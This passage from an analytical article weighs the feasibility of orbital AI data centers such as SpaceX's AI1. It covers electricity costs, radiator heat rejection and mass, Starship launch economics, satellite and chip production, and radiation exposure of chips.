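The published figures support Patel. In Forethought's scenario for a data center on the grid, computing hardware accounts for $25.6 billion of a five-year cost of $37.6 billion, or 68 percent. At the low end of Google's range, electricity for one gigawatt would cost $2.9 billion over the same period, about 8 percent of the total. Power from solar panels with gas backup would cost $5.6 billion, or about 15 percent, even if the owner wrote off the whole power plant in five years. Free energy in orbit would therefore save a company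 around a tenth of its costs. The company would have to pay for launch and radiators out of that saving and any savings on buildings and staff.

Musk's argument is less about the price of electricity than about the difficulty of getting enough of it. According to Fortune's report on the same interview, the case for orbit included red tape and the shortage of land for huge solar arrays. The land argument is weak, at least in the United States. Forethought estimates that 100 GW of solar-powered data centers would need 5,000 to 10,000 square kilometers, about 1 percent of Texas. Permits and grid connections are a more serious obstacle, and Patel's point partly supports Musk here, because if electricity is a small part of the bill, a company can afford to pay far more than the usual price to get it a year earlier.

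But it can also spend that money on the ground. Forethought's most expensive ground scenario, with no grid connection, no gas and enough batteries for several days, costs $42.5 billion per gigawatt. That is only 13 percent more than the grid-connected version, although the estimate assumes the power plant stays in use for 20 years.

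## Getting rid of heat

Critics raise cooling more often than any other problem. A satellite's radiators have to get rid of nearly all the power it uses, because the laser beams carry away so little energy that Turyshev treats it as negligible.

### Why cold space does not cool a chip

A data center in space cools slowly because there is no air or water to carry its heat away, even though the sky away from the Sun's glare has a temperature of about 3 degrees above absolute zero. The Intercept (2026) uses the example of a kettle. On Earth, a boiling kettle taken off the stove warms the surrounding air until the kettle reaches room temperature, but in space it would have no air to warm. A vacuum flask keeps coffee hot for the same reason, and SatNews, in *The “Physics Wall”* (2026), describes the vacuum as a near-perfect insulator.

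A hot object in a vacuum still loses heat by emitting infrared light, but a computer chip is too small to lose much this way. The Intercept quotes a critic who says that a GPU switched on in space "would melt". That is roughly right for a GPU with no radiator. A bare circuit board with 0.06 square meters of surface would have to reach about 420°C to emit 700 watts, hot enough to melt solder but not silicon. The chip would fail or shut itself down long before that. The remedy is to spread the heat over a much larger surface.

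SpaceX presents the vacuum as an advantage and says its satellites cut "cooling power overhead by an order of magnitude" compared with data centers on the ground. This is plausible. Carrying away 150 kW with a water-like coolant that warms by 10 degrees requires pumping 3.6 kg of it per second. Pumps that are 50 percent efficient and work against two atmospheres of pressure would use about 1.4 kW to do this, or 1 percent of the 150 kW. Google and Meta, which run some of the most efficient cooling on the ground, use 7 to 10 percent of their electricity for it, according to Forethought. But critics object mainly to the size and weight of the radiators, which a saving in electricity does not address.

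### The radiation law

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the heat that a surface radiates:

P = εσAT⁴

P is the power in watts, A is the area in square meters, and T is the surface temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). The emissivity, ε, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the surface emits compared with a perfect emitter. σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power.

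A radiator also absorbs heat from sunlight, from sunlight reflected by the Earth, from the Earth's own infrared glow and from other parts of the satellite. If q is the heat absorbed per square meter, the radiator gets rid of only

P = A(εσT⁴ − q)

Direct sunlight is by far the largest of these sources. A black panel facing the Sun would absorb more than it emitted at any temperature a chip could tolerate. Engineers therefore use white coatings that reflect sunlight but emit infrared well. The coating in Forethought's calculation absorbs 9 percent of sunlight and has an emissivity of 0.92. Engineers can also turn the radiator edge-on to the Sun, which is easy in a dawn-dusk orbit because the Sun stays on the same side of the satellite.

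An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, uses 700 watts. A radiator at 60°C (333 kelvins) with an emissivity of 0.92 emits 643 watts per square meter of surface. Turyshev's base case assumes that each square meter also absorbs 150 watts, which leaves 493 watts of net cooling. A panel that radiates from one face therefore needs 1.42 square meters to cool the chip. If both faces have a clear view of space, the panel needs half that area, 0.71 square meters, which is about the size of a small desk.

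Because of the fourth power, the area falls quickly as the temperature rises:

| Radiator temperature | Net heat rejected per face | Panel for 700 W, one face | Panel for 700 W, two faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 235 W/m² | 2.98 m² | 1.49 m² |
| 40°C | 352 W/m² | 1.99 m² | 1.00 m² |
| 60°C | 493 W/m² | 1.42 m² | 0.71 m² |
| 80°C | 661 W/m² | 1.06 m² | 0.53 m² |

### Why the chips limit the temperature

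The radiator is always cooler than the chip, because heat flows only from hot to cold. The temperature drops as heat moves out of the chip's package, into the coolant, and from the coolant to the face of the panel. Forethought notes that modern chips slow themselves down at around 83 to 85°C and that liquid coolant usually runs 15 to 25 degrees below the chip. It estimates that the coolant's practical maximum temperature is perhaps 40 to 60°C.

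Hot chips also waste power, because more current leaks through their transistors and they need a higher voltage to work reliably. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) estimates the effect for Nvidia's Rubin chip. With coolant at 45°C, the chip runs at 2.38 GHz and uses 0.213 joules per token (the small unit of text a language model produces). At 60°C, it slows to 2.05 GHz and uses 0.274 joules per token, 29 percent more.

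The extra heat per token almost exactly cancels the benefit of a hotter radiator. Under the assumptions of the worked example, going from 45 to 60°C reduces the radiator area needed per watt by 22 percent but increases the heat produced per token by 29 percent. The radiator area per token therefore stays about the same, and the satellite needs more solar panels and chips. Gaalema and colleagues extrapolated from a single published operating point, and a chip designed to run hot might do better. Still, running the chips hotter is a much weaker answer to the critics than the fourth-power law suggests.

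Another option is a heat pump, which works like a refrigerator and would let the radiator be hotter than the chips. Forethought considered this more trouble than it was worth, and the arithmetic supports that. Even a perfect heat pump needs 13 percent extra power to raise heat from 40 to 80°C. With Forethought's radiators and Turyshev's solar panels, such a pump would save about 490 square meters of radiator per megawatt of computing power but require about 720 more square meters of solar panel.

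### The published areas nearly agree

IEEE Spectrum's July article, as summarized on Slashdot, gives 1.4 square meters of radiator for one H100 and 2,500 radiators of 80 square meters each for a 100 MW data center. Turyshev gives 2,500 square meters of radiator for 1 MW.

All these estimates assume that each square meter of radiator rejects about 500 watts. IEEE Spectrum's 100 MW facility has 200,000 square meters of radiator, or 2,000 per megawatt. Turyshev's figure is higher only because it includes the extra 25 percent of power that the rest of the satellite uses.

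They could still be wrong in the same direction, since 500 watts per square meter is neither a physical limit nor a very cautious number. Turyshev's radiator is at 77°C, which Turyshev acknowledges is already close to what processors can tolerate, even before counting the temperature drops between the chip and the radiator. At 60°C, the same formula gives about 3,250 square meters. But the formula counts only one radiating face and assumes that other parts of the satellite block 15 percent of the view. If both faces were used, 2,500 square meters of radiating surface would take 1,250 square meters of panel.

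SpaceX's AI1 satellite has 110 square meters of radiator for 120 kW, or about 920 square meters per megawatt. At that ratio, IEEE Spectrum's 100 MW data center would have about 92,000 square meters of radiator, less than half of the magazine's estimate.

Each square meter of AI1's panels has to reject at least 1,090 watts on average, so the panels presumably radiate from both faces. They would then have to be at about 56°C if they absorb as little heat as Forethought assumes, or 67°C if they absorb as much as Turyshev assumes. If the radiator has to reject all 150 kW that the solar array can supply, the range is 73 to 82°C, and in either case the coolant would be warmer than the panels.

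These temperatures are near or above Forethought's ceiling. SpaceX may be counting on chips that tolerate more heat, and it plans to make its own, but by the published numbers AI1's radiator is small for the amount of heat it has to shed. At the average of 160 kW that Musk announced in July, the same panels would have to be about 20 degrees hotter, so SpaceX has presumably enlarged them.

Musk has dismissed such doubts. In March he told SpaceNews, as Tom's Hardware reported, that it was "safe to say SpaceX knows how to do heat rejection in space", and pointed to the Starlink fleet. Those satellites show that SpaceX can build reliable spacecraft in large numbers, but they handle much less power than AI1. By Forethought's figures, even the V3 has an array of only about 50 kW, a third of AI1's.

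The radiators are large, but the solar panels are larger. AI1 has more than five square meters of solar panel for every square meter of radiator, and Turyshev's design has more than two. A solar panel converts only a fraction of the sunlight that falls on it to electricity, while a warm radiator can reject several hundred watts per square meter from each face. If SpaceX can launch and unfold the solar panels, size is not a good reason to think it can't launch the radiators.

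### How much radiators weigh

Critics often cite the International Space Station. Its 70 kW cooling system has 422 square meters of radiator and cost up to $500 million, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis cited by Tom's Hardware. That is only 166 watts per square meter. Forethought puts the station's radiators at about 13 watts per kilogram, which implies about 13 kg per square meter. If AI1's 110-square-meter radiator were that heavy per square meter, it would weigh 1.4 tonnes, most of what the whole satellite appears to weigh.

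Forethought replies that the International Space Station is a bad guide to the radiators a data center would need. Engineers designed the station's radiators in the 1990s to keep people comfortable, and the ammonia coolant exits the radiators at about -40°C. A computer can have much warmer radiators. Radiators have also been too small a part of most satellites' cost for anyone to spend much on making them lighter.

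Forethought calculates two alternatives. The cautious one is a carbon-fiber panel 1.5 mm thick, painted white and radiating from both faces at 20°C. It rejects 633 watts per square meter. The panel weighs 2.4 kg per square meter, and Forethought adds 50% for pumps and pipes, bringing the total to 3.6 kg per square meter, or about 175 watts per kilogram. The lighter version uses a 1 mm carbon-fiber honeycomb at 40°C. It rejects 866 watts per square meter and weighs 2.4 kg per square meter including pumps and pipes, or about 360 watts per kilogram.

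Forethought's cautious panel thus radiates about 13 times as much heat per kilogram as the station's. It radiates 3.8 times as much heat per square meter because it runs warmer, and each square meter is 3.5 times lighter because of its lighter construction. The gain from running warmer is hardly in doubt, because it follows from the radiation law.

Forethought's heat calculation contains a small error. It assumes that the paint absorbs only 9 percent of the Earth's infrared radiation, the same share as for sunlight. But a surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well, and Turyshev's formula accounts for this. Correcting the error lowers the 633 watts by about 8 percent and the 866 watts by about 6 percent. Forethought's totals are still reasonable, because it also assumes full sunlight on one face, which an operator could avoid by turning the panel edge-on.

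The radiators' weight is less certain. Turyshev considers 2 to 10 kg per square meter realistic, including the supporting structure and puncture protection, and uses 5 kg. At that weight, one megawatt of computing power needs 12.5 tonnes of radiator, which works out at 100 watts per kilogram. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center has built carbon-composite radiators and tested them on the ground, and Forethought infers about 90 watts per kilogram from the results. The tested hardware supports Turyshev's figure better than Forethought's own.

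Punctures are one reason for the difference. A small piece of debris that pierces a coolant channel can drain the loop, and the expected number of hits grows with the radiator's area and its time in orbit. In Turyshev's model, the chance of completing a mission without a puncture falls exponentially with both. If a radiator of AI1's size had a 90 percent chance of avoiding punctures, one of 2,500 square meters in the same orbit would have a 9 percent chance over the same period. Large radiators therefore need separate sections with valves between them, which add weight. A constellation of small satellites is already partly protected, because a leak can disable at most one satellite. AI1 also has redundant pumped loops and shielding against debris, according to Notebookcheck's *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space*.

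### Whether cooling is only 2 to 5 percent of the cost

In Forethought's cost model, thermal hardware accounts for 4.5 percent of the total cost if launch costs $250 per kilogram, and about 2 percent at $100. The hardware would cost less than the roughly $3 billion per gigawatt that Forethought says data centers on the ground spend on cooling over a comparable period.

This result depends on very cheap manufacturing as well as light panels. Forethought's conservative scenario costs $48.2 billion per gigawatt, and 4.5 percent of that is about $2.2 billion. At 175 watts per kilogram, one gigawatt of heat needs 5,700 tonnes of radiator, which leaves $380 per kilogram. The $100 scenario leaves about $250. If these amounts include launch, SpaceX or its suppliers would have to build a carbon-fiber radiator with pumps and plumbing for around $150 per kilogram or less. At $500 million, the station's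 system would have cost more than $90,000 per kilogram. Mass production would make radiators far cheaper than a single system built for a crewed station, but the price has to fall by a factor of several hundred.

Forethought also estimates that in a worst case, with no improvement on the station's design, heavier radiators would add more than $8 billion per gigawatt at a launch cost of $250 per kilogram, $3.5 billion at $100 and $1.7 billion at $50. These amounts seem too low because they correspond to about 34,000 tonnes of extra radiator, while a gigawatt of heat would take 77,000 tonnes in all at 13 watts per kilogram. The true worst case is about twice as expensive as Forethought's, and nobody could make money with it at $250 per kilogram.

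But nobody is proposing to fly the station's radiators. The table below shows what it would cost to launch, but not build, each kind of radiator for one gigawatt of computing power, including Turyshev's extra 25 percent for the heat from other equipment.

| Radiator | Heat rejected per kg | Weight per MW | At $1,500/kg | At $250/kg | At $100/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space station | 13 W | 96 t | $144 billion | $24 billion | $9.6 billion |
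| Turyshev's base case | 100 W | 12.5 t | $19 billion | $3.1 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Forethought, cautious | 175 W | 7.1 t | $11 billion | $1.8 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Forethought, lighter | 360 W | 3.5 t | $5.2 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.3 billion |

At today's launch cost of about $1,500 per kilogram, launching even the lightest design costs more than all the cooling for a ground data center. At $250 per kilogram, launching Turyshev's design costs about as much as cooling on the ground, and at $100 it costs less than half as much.

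### Solar cell, chip and radiator in one panel

Most designs collect power over a large area, send it to a compact computer and then spread the heat out again. Gaalema and colleagues at the University of Austin propose radiating the heat where it is produced. Their satellite would consist of thousands of thin panels, each with solar cells on the front, a small computer in the middle and a radiator on the back.

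A panel measures 1.7 by 1.7 meters, or 2.9 square meters, and supplies 1 kW to its chips. The back therefore has to reject only about 350 watts of chip heat per square meter, plus some heat that leaks through from the solar cells and some from the Earth. The radiation law gives a temperature of about 22°C under ideal conditions at an altitude of 1,000 km. With the solar cells the researchers prefer, which have to shed some of their own heat through the back, the temperature would be about 35°C.

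A flat, sealed box called a vapor chamber spreads the heat across the panel. It is about 2 mm thick inside and contains a little water at low pressure. The water evaporates next to the chips, and the vapor moves to cooler parts of the box and condenses there. A fine mesh draws the liquid back without a pump. By the researchers' rough estimate, the temperature varies by only about 5 degrees between the chips and the rest of the panel. The chips would run at about 40°C, compared with 85 to 90°C for a Rubin chip in an ordinary liquid-cooled rack, so they would be faster and use less power.

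The radiator also holds up the solar cells, which saves the weight of a separate frame. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that 16,000 panels, in a strip 20 meters wide and 2.2 km long, would provide 16 MW and weigh 150 tons, light enough for one Starship to carry. A puncture would presumably disable one panel and reduce the satellite's power by 1 kW.

This is the most elegant answer to the cooling objection, but it has not been built. The design relies on custom versions of nearly every part, including solar cells with a thin layer of perovskite on silicon that are 27 percent efficient at 70°C. It is also based on a dawn-dusk orbit at 1,000 km having no eclipses, whereas Cooper and Nikas put the longest eclipse at 13 minutes. The panels are so light that they store little heat, and by a rough calculation the water in them would start to freeze within about five minutes of losing power. The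 chambers would therefore have to survive repeated freezing or carry heaters and batteries. A computer more than two kilometers long would also have slower connections between its chips than one that fits in a rack.

The start-up Sophia Space is developing a similar product, flat tiles that combine solar cells, computing and passive cooling, in arrays of up to 2,500 tiles.

### What has flown

Nobody has flown a radiator as light as Forethought's at the scale of a data center. The closest test of cooling an AI chip in orbit is Starcloud-1, a 60 kg satellite that carried the first H100 in space. Starcloud says it trained a small language model on the satellite. Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU* (2025) called the chip's operation successful.

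That is compatible with Genkina's remark that the radiator was too weak for full power. A chip without enough cooling can run below its rated power and finish the same work more slowly. At 60°C, a panel half the size of the one in the worked example would support about 350 watts. Genkina gave no power or temperature reading, so it is not clear how far short the radiator fell.

If Genkina is right, Starcloud-1 shows that an AI chip can work in orbit, but not that anyone can cool one at full power within a tight weight limit. This is weak evidence against larger satellites, because the required radiator area is easy to calculate and a company building a small, cheap test satellite may accept a slower chip. But the first AI1 satellites will have to reject more than 170 times an H100's full heat, with a radiator that is small by the published estimates. SpaceX plans to fly prototypes in early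 2027, according to Notebookcheck.

Cooling is therefore physically possible but, at today's launch prices, prohibitively expensive. Launching the solar panels is also prohibitively expensive, and they weigh more than the radiators in Turyshev's base case. If Starship becomes cheap enough to launch the panels profitably, radiators of the weight Turyshev assumes are unlikely to stop the project.

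## Launch mass, rockets and satellite factories

Rockets have to lift every panel, radiator and chip in an orbital data center. Critics object that a large constellation would weigh more than everything rockets have ever put into orbit. That is true by a wide margin for SpaceX's million satellites, but a first gigawatt would require much less mass.

### What a kilowatt weighs

In Turyshev's base case, which has no batteries, the solar panels and radiators weigh 29.4 kg for each kilowatt of computing power. The radiators account for 12.5 kg and the panels for 16.9 kg, which implies that new panels produce 100 watts per kilogram. The frame, thrusters, lasers, electronics and computer packaging add 5 to 30 kg, depending on the design, for a total of 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt.

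The panel weight is uncertain too. Turyshev cites a survey of spacecraft whose panels produce between 30 and 165 watts per kilogram. At those extremes, the 16.9 kg would become 56 kg or 10 kg.

SpaceX's ratio for AI1 works out to 14 to 18 kg per kilowatt, about half the low end of Turyshev's range. At Turyshev's weights, AI1's 150 kW solar array would weigh 1.5 tonnes and its 110 square meters of radiator another 0.55 tonnes, for a total of 2.05 tonnes. The whole satellite seems to weigh between 1.7 and 2.1 tonnes. That would leave at most 100 kg for the computers and everything else, while a GB300 rack on the ground weighs well over a tonne.

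SpaceX's figure is still possible. With panels at 165 watts per kilogram and radiators at 2 kg per square meter, the lightest values Turyshev considers realistic, the panels and radiators would together weigh 1.1 tonnes, leaving 0.6 to 1 tonne for the rest. SpaceX would also have to remove much of the metal from the rack. Forethought's cheaper scenarios similarly assume servers that weigh 17 or 54 percent less than on the ground. To reach that figure, AI1 therefore needs nearly all its main parts to be close to the lightest that anyone considers realistic. Until SpaceX flies one, 40 kg per kilowatt is a safer number to plan with.

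Even 40 kg per kilowatt may be too low for the half of the constellation in orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator. By Turyshev's formulas, those satellites would need another 13 to 18 kg per kilowatt for batteries and extra panels, unless they do less computing while in the Earth's shadow.

### From kilowatts to flights

At 40 kg per kilowatt, one gigawatt of computing power weighs 40,000 tonnes. Launching it would take 267 Starship flights carrying 150 tonnes each. The table extends this to the whole constellation, counting all 120 GW as computing power, and repeats the calculation with SpaceX's ratio.

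| | At 40 kg per kW | At SpaceX's 14–18 kg per kW |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of 1 GW | 40,000 t | 14,300–17,900 t |
| Flights for 1 GW | 267 | 95–119 |
| Weight of 120 GW | 4.8 million t | 1.7–2.1 million t |
| Flights for 120 GW | 32,000 | 11,400–14,300 |
| Flights per year, if satellites last five years | 6,400 | 2,300–2,900 |
| Flights per day | 17 or 18 | 6–8 |

IEEE Spectrum reached a similar total by counting satellites. According to Slashdot's summary, it assumed a Starship would carry up to 60, so launching a million would take 16,666 flights. Sixty AI1 satellites would weigh 100 to 130 tonnes, which is a plausible load.

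Rockets have made roughly 7,000 orbital launches since 1957, by IEEE Spectrum's count. If its satellites weighed 40 kg per kilowatt, SpaceX would need nearly that many launches every year. In 2025 the world made somewhat more than 300 orbital launches, 165 of them by SpaceX. Musk estimates that all these launches carried about 3,000 tons, which is around 10 tons each. If every launch in history had carried that much, which overstates what early rockets could lift, the total would be about 70,000 tonnes. The full constellation would weigh nearly 70 times that, or 25 to 30 times by SpaceX's figures.

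One gigawatt of orbital data centers would weigh less than this rough historical total but about 13 times as much as everything launched in 2025. Only a much bigger rocket that flies more often could change these proportions, and none has entered regular service in 2026. Starship's four flights this year have all been tests.

Comparing the plan with past launches shows how far SpaceX has to go, but it is weak evidence that the plan is impossible. SpaceX already has permission for 25 Starship flights a year from its Texas site. At 150 tonnes each, those flights would lift 3,750 tonnes, more than all the world's rockets lifted in 2025. The rest of the objection depends on whether Starship can fly often and cheaply.

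### How reuse lowers the cost

Starship has two stages. The booster, Super Heavy, lifts the upper stage for the first few minutes of the flight and then returns to the launch site. The upper stage, also called Starship or the Ship, carries the cargo to orbit. Two mechanical arms on the launch tower are supposed to catch both stages so that SpaceX can refuel and relaunch them.

Most rockets make one flight, so the customer pays for a whole new rocket. If a rocket flies ten times, each flight has to cover only a tenth of its construction cost. Forethought estimates the effect for Starship, assuming that SpaceX can build a booster for $60 million and an upper stage for $30 million:

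| Flights per booster | Flights per upper stage | Share of construction cost | Operations and refurbishment | Payload | Cost per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $90 million | $5 million | 200 t | $475 |
| 10 | 1 | $36 million | $5 million | 180 t | $228 |
| 10 | 10 | $9 million | $5 million | 150 t | $93 |
| 25 | 25 | $3.6 million | $4 million | 150 t | $51 |
| 50 | 50 | $1.8 million | $3 million | 150 t | $32 |
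| 100 | 100 | $0.9 million | $2 million | 150 t | $19 |

The payload falls as SpaceX reuses more of the rocket, because a stage that returns needs fuel and equipment for landing. Most of the saving from reuse comes in the first ten flights. After that, SpaceX gains little by building more durable rockets unless it also makes each flight cheaper. Propellant costs about $900,000 per launch and ground operations perhaps $1.1 million, so Forethought puts the practical minimum cost at about $13 per kilogram with a payload of 150 tonnes.

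Launch cost depends heavily on reusing the upper stage. With a reusable booster alone, the cost is $228 per kilogram, close to Forethought's $250 threshold for solar power in orbit but more than twice the $100 at which it expects a whole orbital data center to match one on the ground. SpaceX has flown one Falcon 9 booster 33 times, and around 15 flights is typical, but it discards the rocket's upper stage after every launch. Starship's upper stage is harder to reuse than any booster because it returns from orbital speed, which heats its underside to more than 1,400°C.

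The most doubtful number in the table is the $5 million for operations and refurbishment. If SpaceX had to spend another $20 million on repairs after each flight, ten reuses would lower the cost only to $227 per kilogram, the same as discarding the upper stage. The Space Shuttle's record is one reason for doubt. NASA could in principle reuse the shuttles, but Smith (2026) notes in *SpaceX Catches a Starship* that five of them returned from orbit 133 times in 30 years, which is less than one flight per shuttle per year.

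Forethought also leaves out the cost of the launch sites. SpaceX plans to spend up to $100 billion on a new one in Louisiana, according to *SpaceX计划将得州星舰发射频次提升至每年456次，正接受美国政府审查* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Spread over 20 years at 456 flights a year, that spending would add $73 to the cost of launching each kilogram, even without interest. At 6,400 flights a year, it would add only $5. Launches will therefore be cheap only if there are a great many of them, and SpaceX hopes data centers will create that demand.

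### What SpaceX pays and what customers pay

All the figures in Forethought's table are costs to SpaceX. The price a customer pays also has to cover development, idle equipment and profit. Turyshev uses the public price of a dedicated Falcon 9 flight as a benchmark, which is about $3,400 per kilogram. That is more than twice the $1,500 that Forethought gives as the current cost of reaching orbit.

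SpaceX can launch its own satellites without paying a profit margin, an advantage Google and Starcloud lack unless they negotiate one. If Starship cost SpaceX $93 per kilogram to launch and SpaceX charged outside customers $1,000, those customers would pay a third less than Forethought's figure for today. SpaceX could still launch its own data centers for less than a tenth of what its customers paid per kilogram.

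Competition would normally push the price down toward the cost, but Forethought finds that Starship's closest competitors are three to five years behind. Blue Origin's New Glenn carries 45 tonnes and has a reusable booster, but Blue Origin has shelved work on a reusable upper stage. China does not expect to fly its Long March 9, which would carry 150 tonnes, before 2030.

SpaceX's low internal cost is also a little misleading while Starship flights are scarce, because SpaceX cannot sell a flight that carries data centers or use it for something else. It needs Starship for its new V3 Starlink satellites, which are too large for Falcon rockets, and for NASA's Moon landings, each of which will need several flights to refuel the lander in orbit. Until SpaceX has flights to spare, the real cost of launching an AI1 is what the most valuable alternative flight would have earned.

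### Where Starship stands

SpaceX has flown Starship 15 times. The four flights in 2026 used its third version, V3, and SpaceX made rapid progress with the upper stage.

On Flight 13 in July, the upper stage released 20 Starlink V3 satellites. Cameron and Kovac (2026), in *SpaceX launches Starship on successful test flight*, reported that the booster's landing burn appeared to fail and that the booster exploded when it hit the water. Flight 14 on September 28 was the first to reach orbit. Kite (2026), in *SpaceX achieves orbit with Starship Flight 14 before cutting test mission short*, reported that the flight also deployed satellites, but that controllers cut the test short. The upper stage came down in the North Pacific after a little more than three hours.

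Flight 15 lifted off on November 13, deployed 26 Starlink V3 satellites and circled the Earth 14 times. The upper stage spent 22 hours in space before the tower's arms caught it in Texas the next day. This was the first time SpaceX had recovered a Starship from orbit, according to CBS News' *SpaceX pulls off dramatic midair catch of Starship rocket* (2026).

SpaceX had hoped to catch both stages, but the booster's engines stopped too soon on the way back, and its guidance system sent it into the Gulf. SpaceX has caught three boosters, on Flights 5, 7 and 8, and has reflown one, but all three were versions older than V3.

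No upper stage has flown twice. The catch did not prove that one can, because SpaceX still has to examine the heat shield and engines, as Greenwood (2026) pointed out in *What Elon Musk’s SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions*. Two days after the catch, Musk thought the caught stage could probably fly again after a few weeks of refurbishment, but that immediate reuse would require changes, according to the Brazilian site TecStudio's *Elon Musk diz que Starship Ship 42 pode voar de novo* (2026). By November 21 he had decided to put it on display instead, Wall (2026) reported in *SpaceX will retire 1st Starship upper stage ever caught by 'chopsticks'*. That is understandable for a historic vehicle, but it postpones the reflight on which the cost estimates most depend. V3 still belongs in the first row of Forethought's table.

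The payload of 150 tonnes is also a target. New Space Economy, a Canadian website, estimates that the second version of Starship could carry about 35 tons in reusable form and says the goal for the third version is more than 100 tons. The spaceflight site Supercluster lists 100 to 150 tonnes. At 100 tonnes per flight, launching a gigawatt at 40 kg per kilowatt would take 400 flights instead of 267, and the cost at ten reuses would rise from $93 to $140 per kilogram.

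A larger version, V4, is supposed to solve this. Musk told Wall (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceX’s Starship, already the largest rocket on Earth*, that its upper stage will be about 70 m long, some 40 percent longer than the present one, and will hold over 60 percent more propellant. SpaceX expects V4 to carry 200 tons, but the redesign may mean repeating some landing and reuse tests.

### From four flights a year to thousands

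The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, allows SpaceX 25 Starship launches a year from Starbase, its site in South Texas (FAA, *Notice of Intent to Prepare a Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement*, 2026). In October, Wall (2026) reported in *SpaceX wants to launch Starship more than 450 times per year* that SpaceX had asked to raise the limit to 456.

SpaceX would increase launches in two phases, first to as many as 100 a year, at any hour and on any day, and within several years to as many as 456, on weekdays only. The FAA is reviewing the effects on air quality, wildlife and the coast. Launches also disrupt air traffic, because airlines have to avoid areas where debris could fall if a rocket exploded.

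At 150 tonnes per flight, 456 launches a year from one site would put 68,400 tonnes into orbit. That could carry 1.7 GW of new computing power at 40 kg per kilowatt, or about 4 to 5 GW at SpaceX's own ratio. To keep 120 GW in service, SpaceX would need 14 such sites at 40 kg per kilowatt, or five or six at its own ratio. It has plans for three, in Texas, Florida and Louisiana, though Musk has spoken of several launches an hour within ten years, which would be far more than 456 a year from each site.

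SpaceX has increased its launch rate quickly before. Forethought notes a rise from about 25 Falcon 9 rockets in 2020 to 165 in 2025. It presents these as rockets built, but SpaceX reuses the boosters, so the numbers are better read as flights. If Starship's launch rate grew at the same pace, about 46 percent a year, from four flights in 2026, it would reach 6,400 a year in the mid-2040s, and 2,300 only two or three years earlier. A new rocket's launch rate can grow faster than that from such a low start, and SpaceX has more money and experience than it had in 2020. But to reach 6,400 flights a year by 2031, it would have to more than quadruple the number of flights every year for five years.

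In Forethought's slower scenario, SpaceX achieves rapid reuse in mid-2030, and in 2031 a fleet of 18 Starships makes 1,095 launches and delivers about 4 GW. At 150 tonnes per flight, this implies 41 kg per kilowatt, about the same as in the worked example. Forethought calls the scenario conservative, but each Starship would have to make about 61 flights in one year, nearly twice as many as the most-used Falcon booster has made in total. If each Starship made only the 10 to 25 flights that Forethought uses for its main cost estimates, 18 of them could not make 1,095 launches.

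The number of flights each Starship lasts also determines how many new ones SpaceX has to build. To make 6,400 flights a year with rockets that last ten flights, it would need 640 new boosters and 640 new upper stages a year. If they lasted 25 flights, it would need 256 of each. SpaceX is building two large assembly halls, which it calls Gigabays, in Texas and Florida, and has discussed an eventual goal of about 365 Starships a year. At that rate, each rocket would have to last at least 18 flights. Boeing, which has been building 737 airliners for decades, makes 38 to 42 of them a month, or up to about 500 a year.

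### Building 200,000 satellites a year

IEEE Spectrum's 25 years for a million satellites assumes a production rate of 40,000 a year, ten times Starlink's present 4,000 or so.

This estimate is too favorable to SpaceX because it ignores replacement. If satellites last five years, a factory that makes 40,000 a year can keep at most 200,000 in service. After the fifth year, every new satellite would only replace an old one. IEEE Spectrum's estimate that launching the constellation would take a decade at ten times SpaceX's 2025 launch rate also ignores replacement. At that rate, with 60 satellites per flight, the constellation would stop growing at about half a million.

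Maintaining a million satellites requires 200,000 new ones a year, or about 550 a day. That is 50 times Starlink's present rate, and an AI1 is bigger and more complicated than a Starlink satellite.

SpaceX has already produced satellites on a larger scale than anyone before it, and its Starlink satellites make up about two thirds of the roughly 14,500 now active. It has told regulators that it wants no fixed deadline for the million satellites, so it can expand its factories as demand grows. Building 200,000 spacecraft a year would be extraordinary, but a large car factory makes more vehicles than that, each weighing about as much as an AI1. Forethought uses Tesla, Musk's car company, as a guide to how fast SpaceX might build rocket factories, but the comparison suits satellite factories better. Tesla opened five very large factories between 2016 and 2022 and built the one in Shanghai in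 168 working days.

Satellite production also depends on the supply of parts. SpaceX could probably get enough solar cells, since 200,000 satellites a year at 150 kW each would need 30 GW of panels, and the world's solar industry makes several hundred gigawatts a year. Radiators are a bigger problem. At 110 square meters per satellite, SpaceX would need 22 square kilometers of lightweight, liquid-cooled panel every year. No industry makes such a product in anything like that quantity, so SpaceX would have to create one. That takes no new science, but it makes Musk's timetable very hard to believe.

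### Chips may run out first

Forethought thinks that by the time Starship is cheap and frequent enough, chip production may limit orbital data centers more than launches do.

If each satellite carried one 72-GPU rack, 200,000 satellites a year would need 14.4 million top-end GPUs. Ars Technica's upper estimate of 100 million GPUs for the constellation implies 20 million a year over five years. Measured by power, SpaceX would need 24 GW of chips a year. If the rest of the industry takes four years to build the 100 GW on the ground that Forethought cites for 2030, it will need 25 GW a year, so SpaceX would need about as many chips as all its competitors combined.

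SpaceX hopes to avoid this limit by making its own chips with Tesla. A new chip factory would have to master one of the most difficult kinds of manufacturing and then grow to match the output of established producers. Until then, every chip SpaceX launched would be one that it or another company could have used on the ground.

A chip shortage would also weaken Musk's case for going to orbit, which rests on a shortage of electricity. If chips are scarcer than electricity, companies on the ground can power all the chips they can buy, and launching some into space will not increase total computing capacity.

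## Radiation, failed chips and repair

Chips in orbit are exposed to much more radiation than chips on the ground, and no technician can replace the ones that fail. Radiation looks manageable in the lower orbits, but failed chips add a real cost because they leave working panels and radiators unused.

### How charged particles harm a chip

Most of the particles that reach a shielded computer in low Earth orbit are protons, many of them trapped in the Earth's magnetic field. The rest are mainly cosmic rays from outside the solar system.

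Some radiation damage builds up slowly, and restarting the chip does not reverse it. Particles leave electric charge in the transistors' thin insulating layers, and the transistors then leak current, switch at the wrong voltage and eventually stop working. Engineers measure the accumulated dose in rads.

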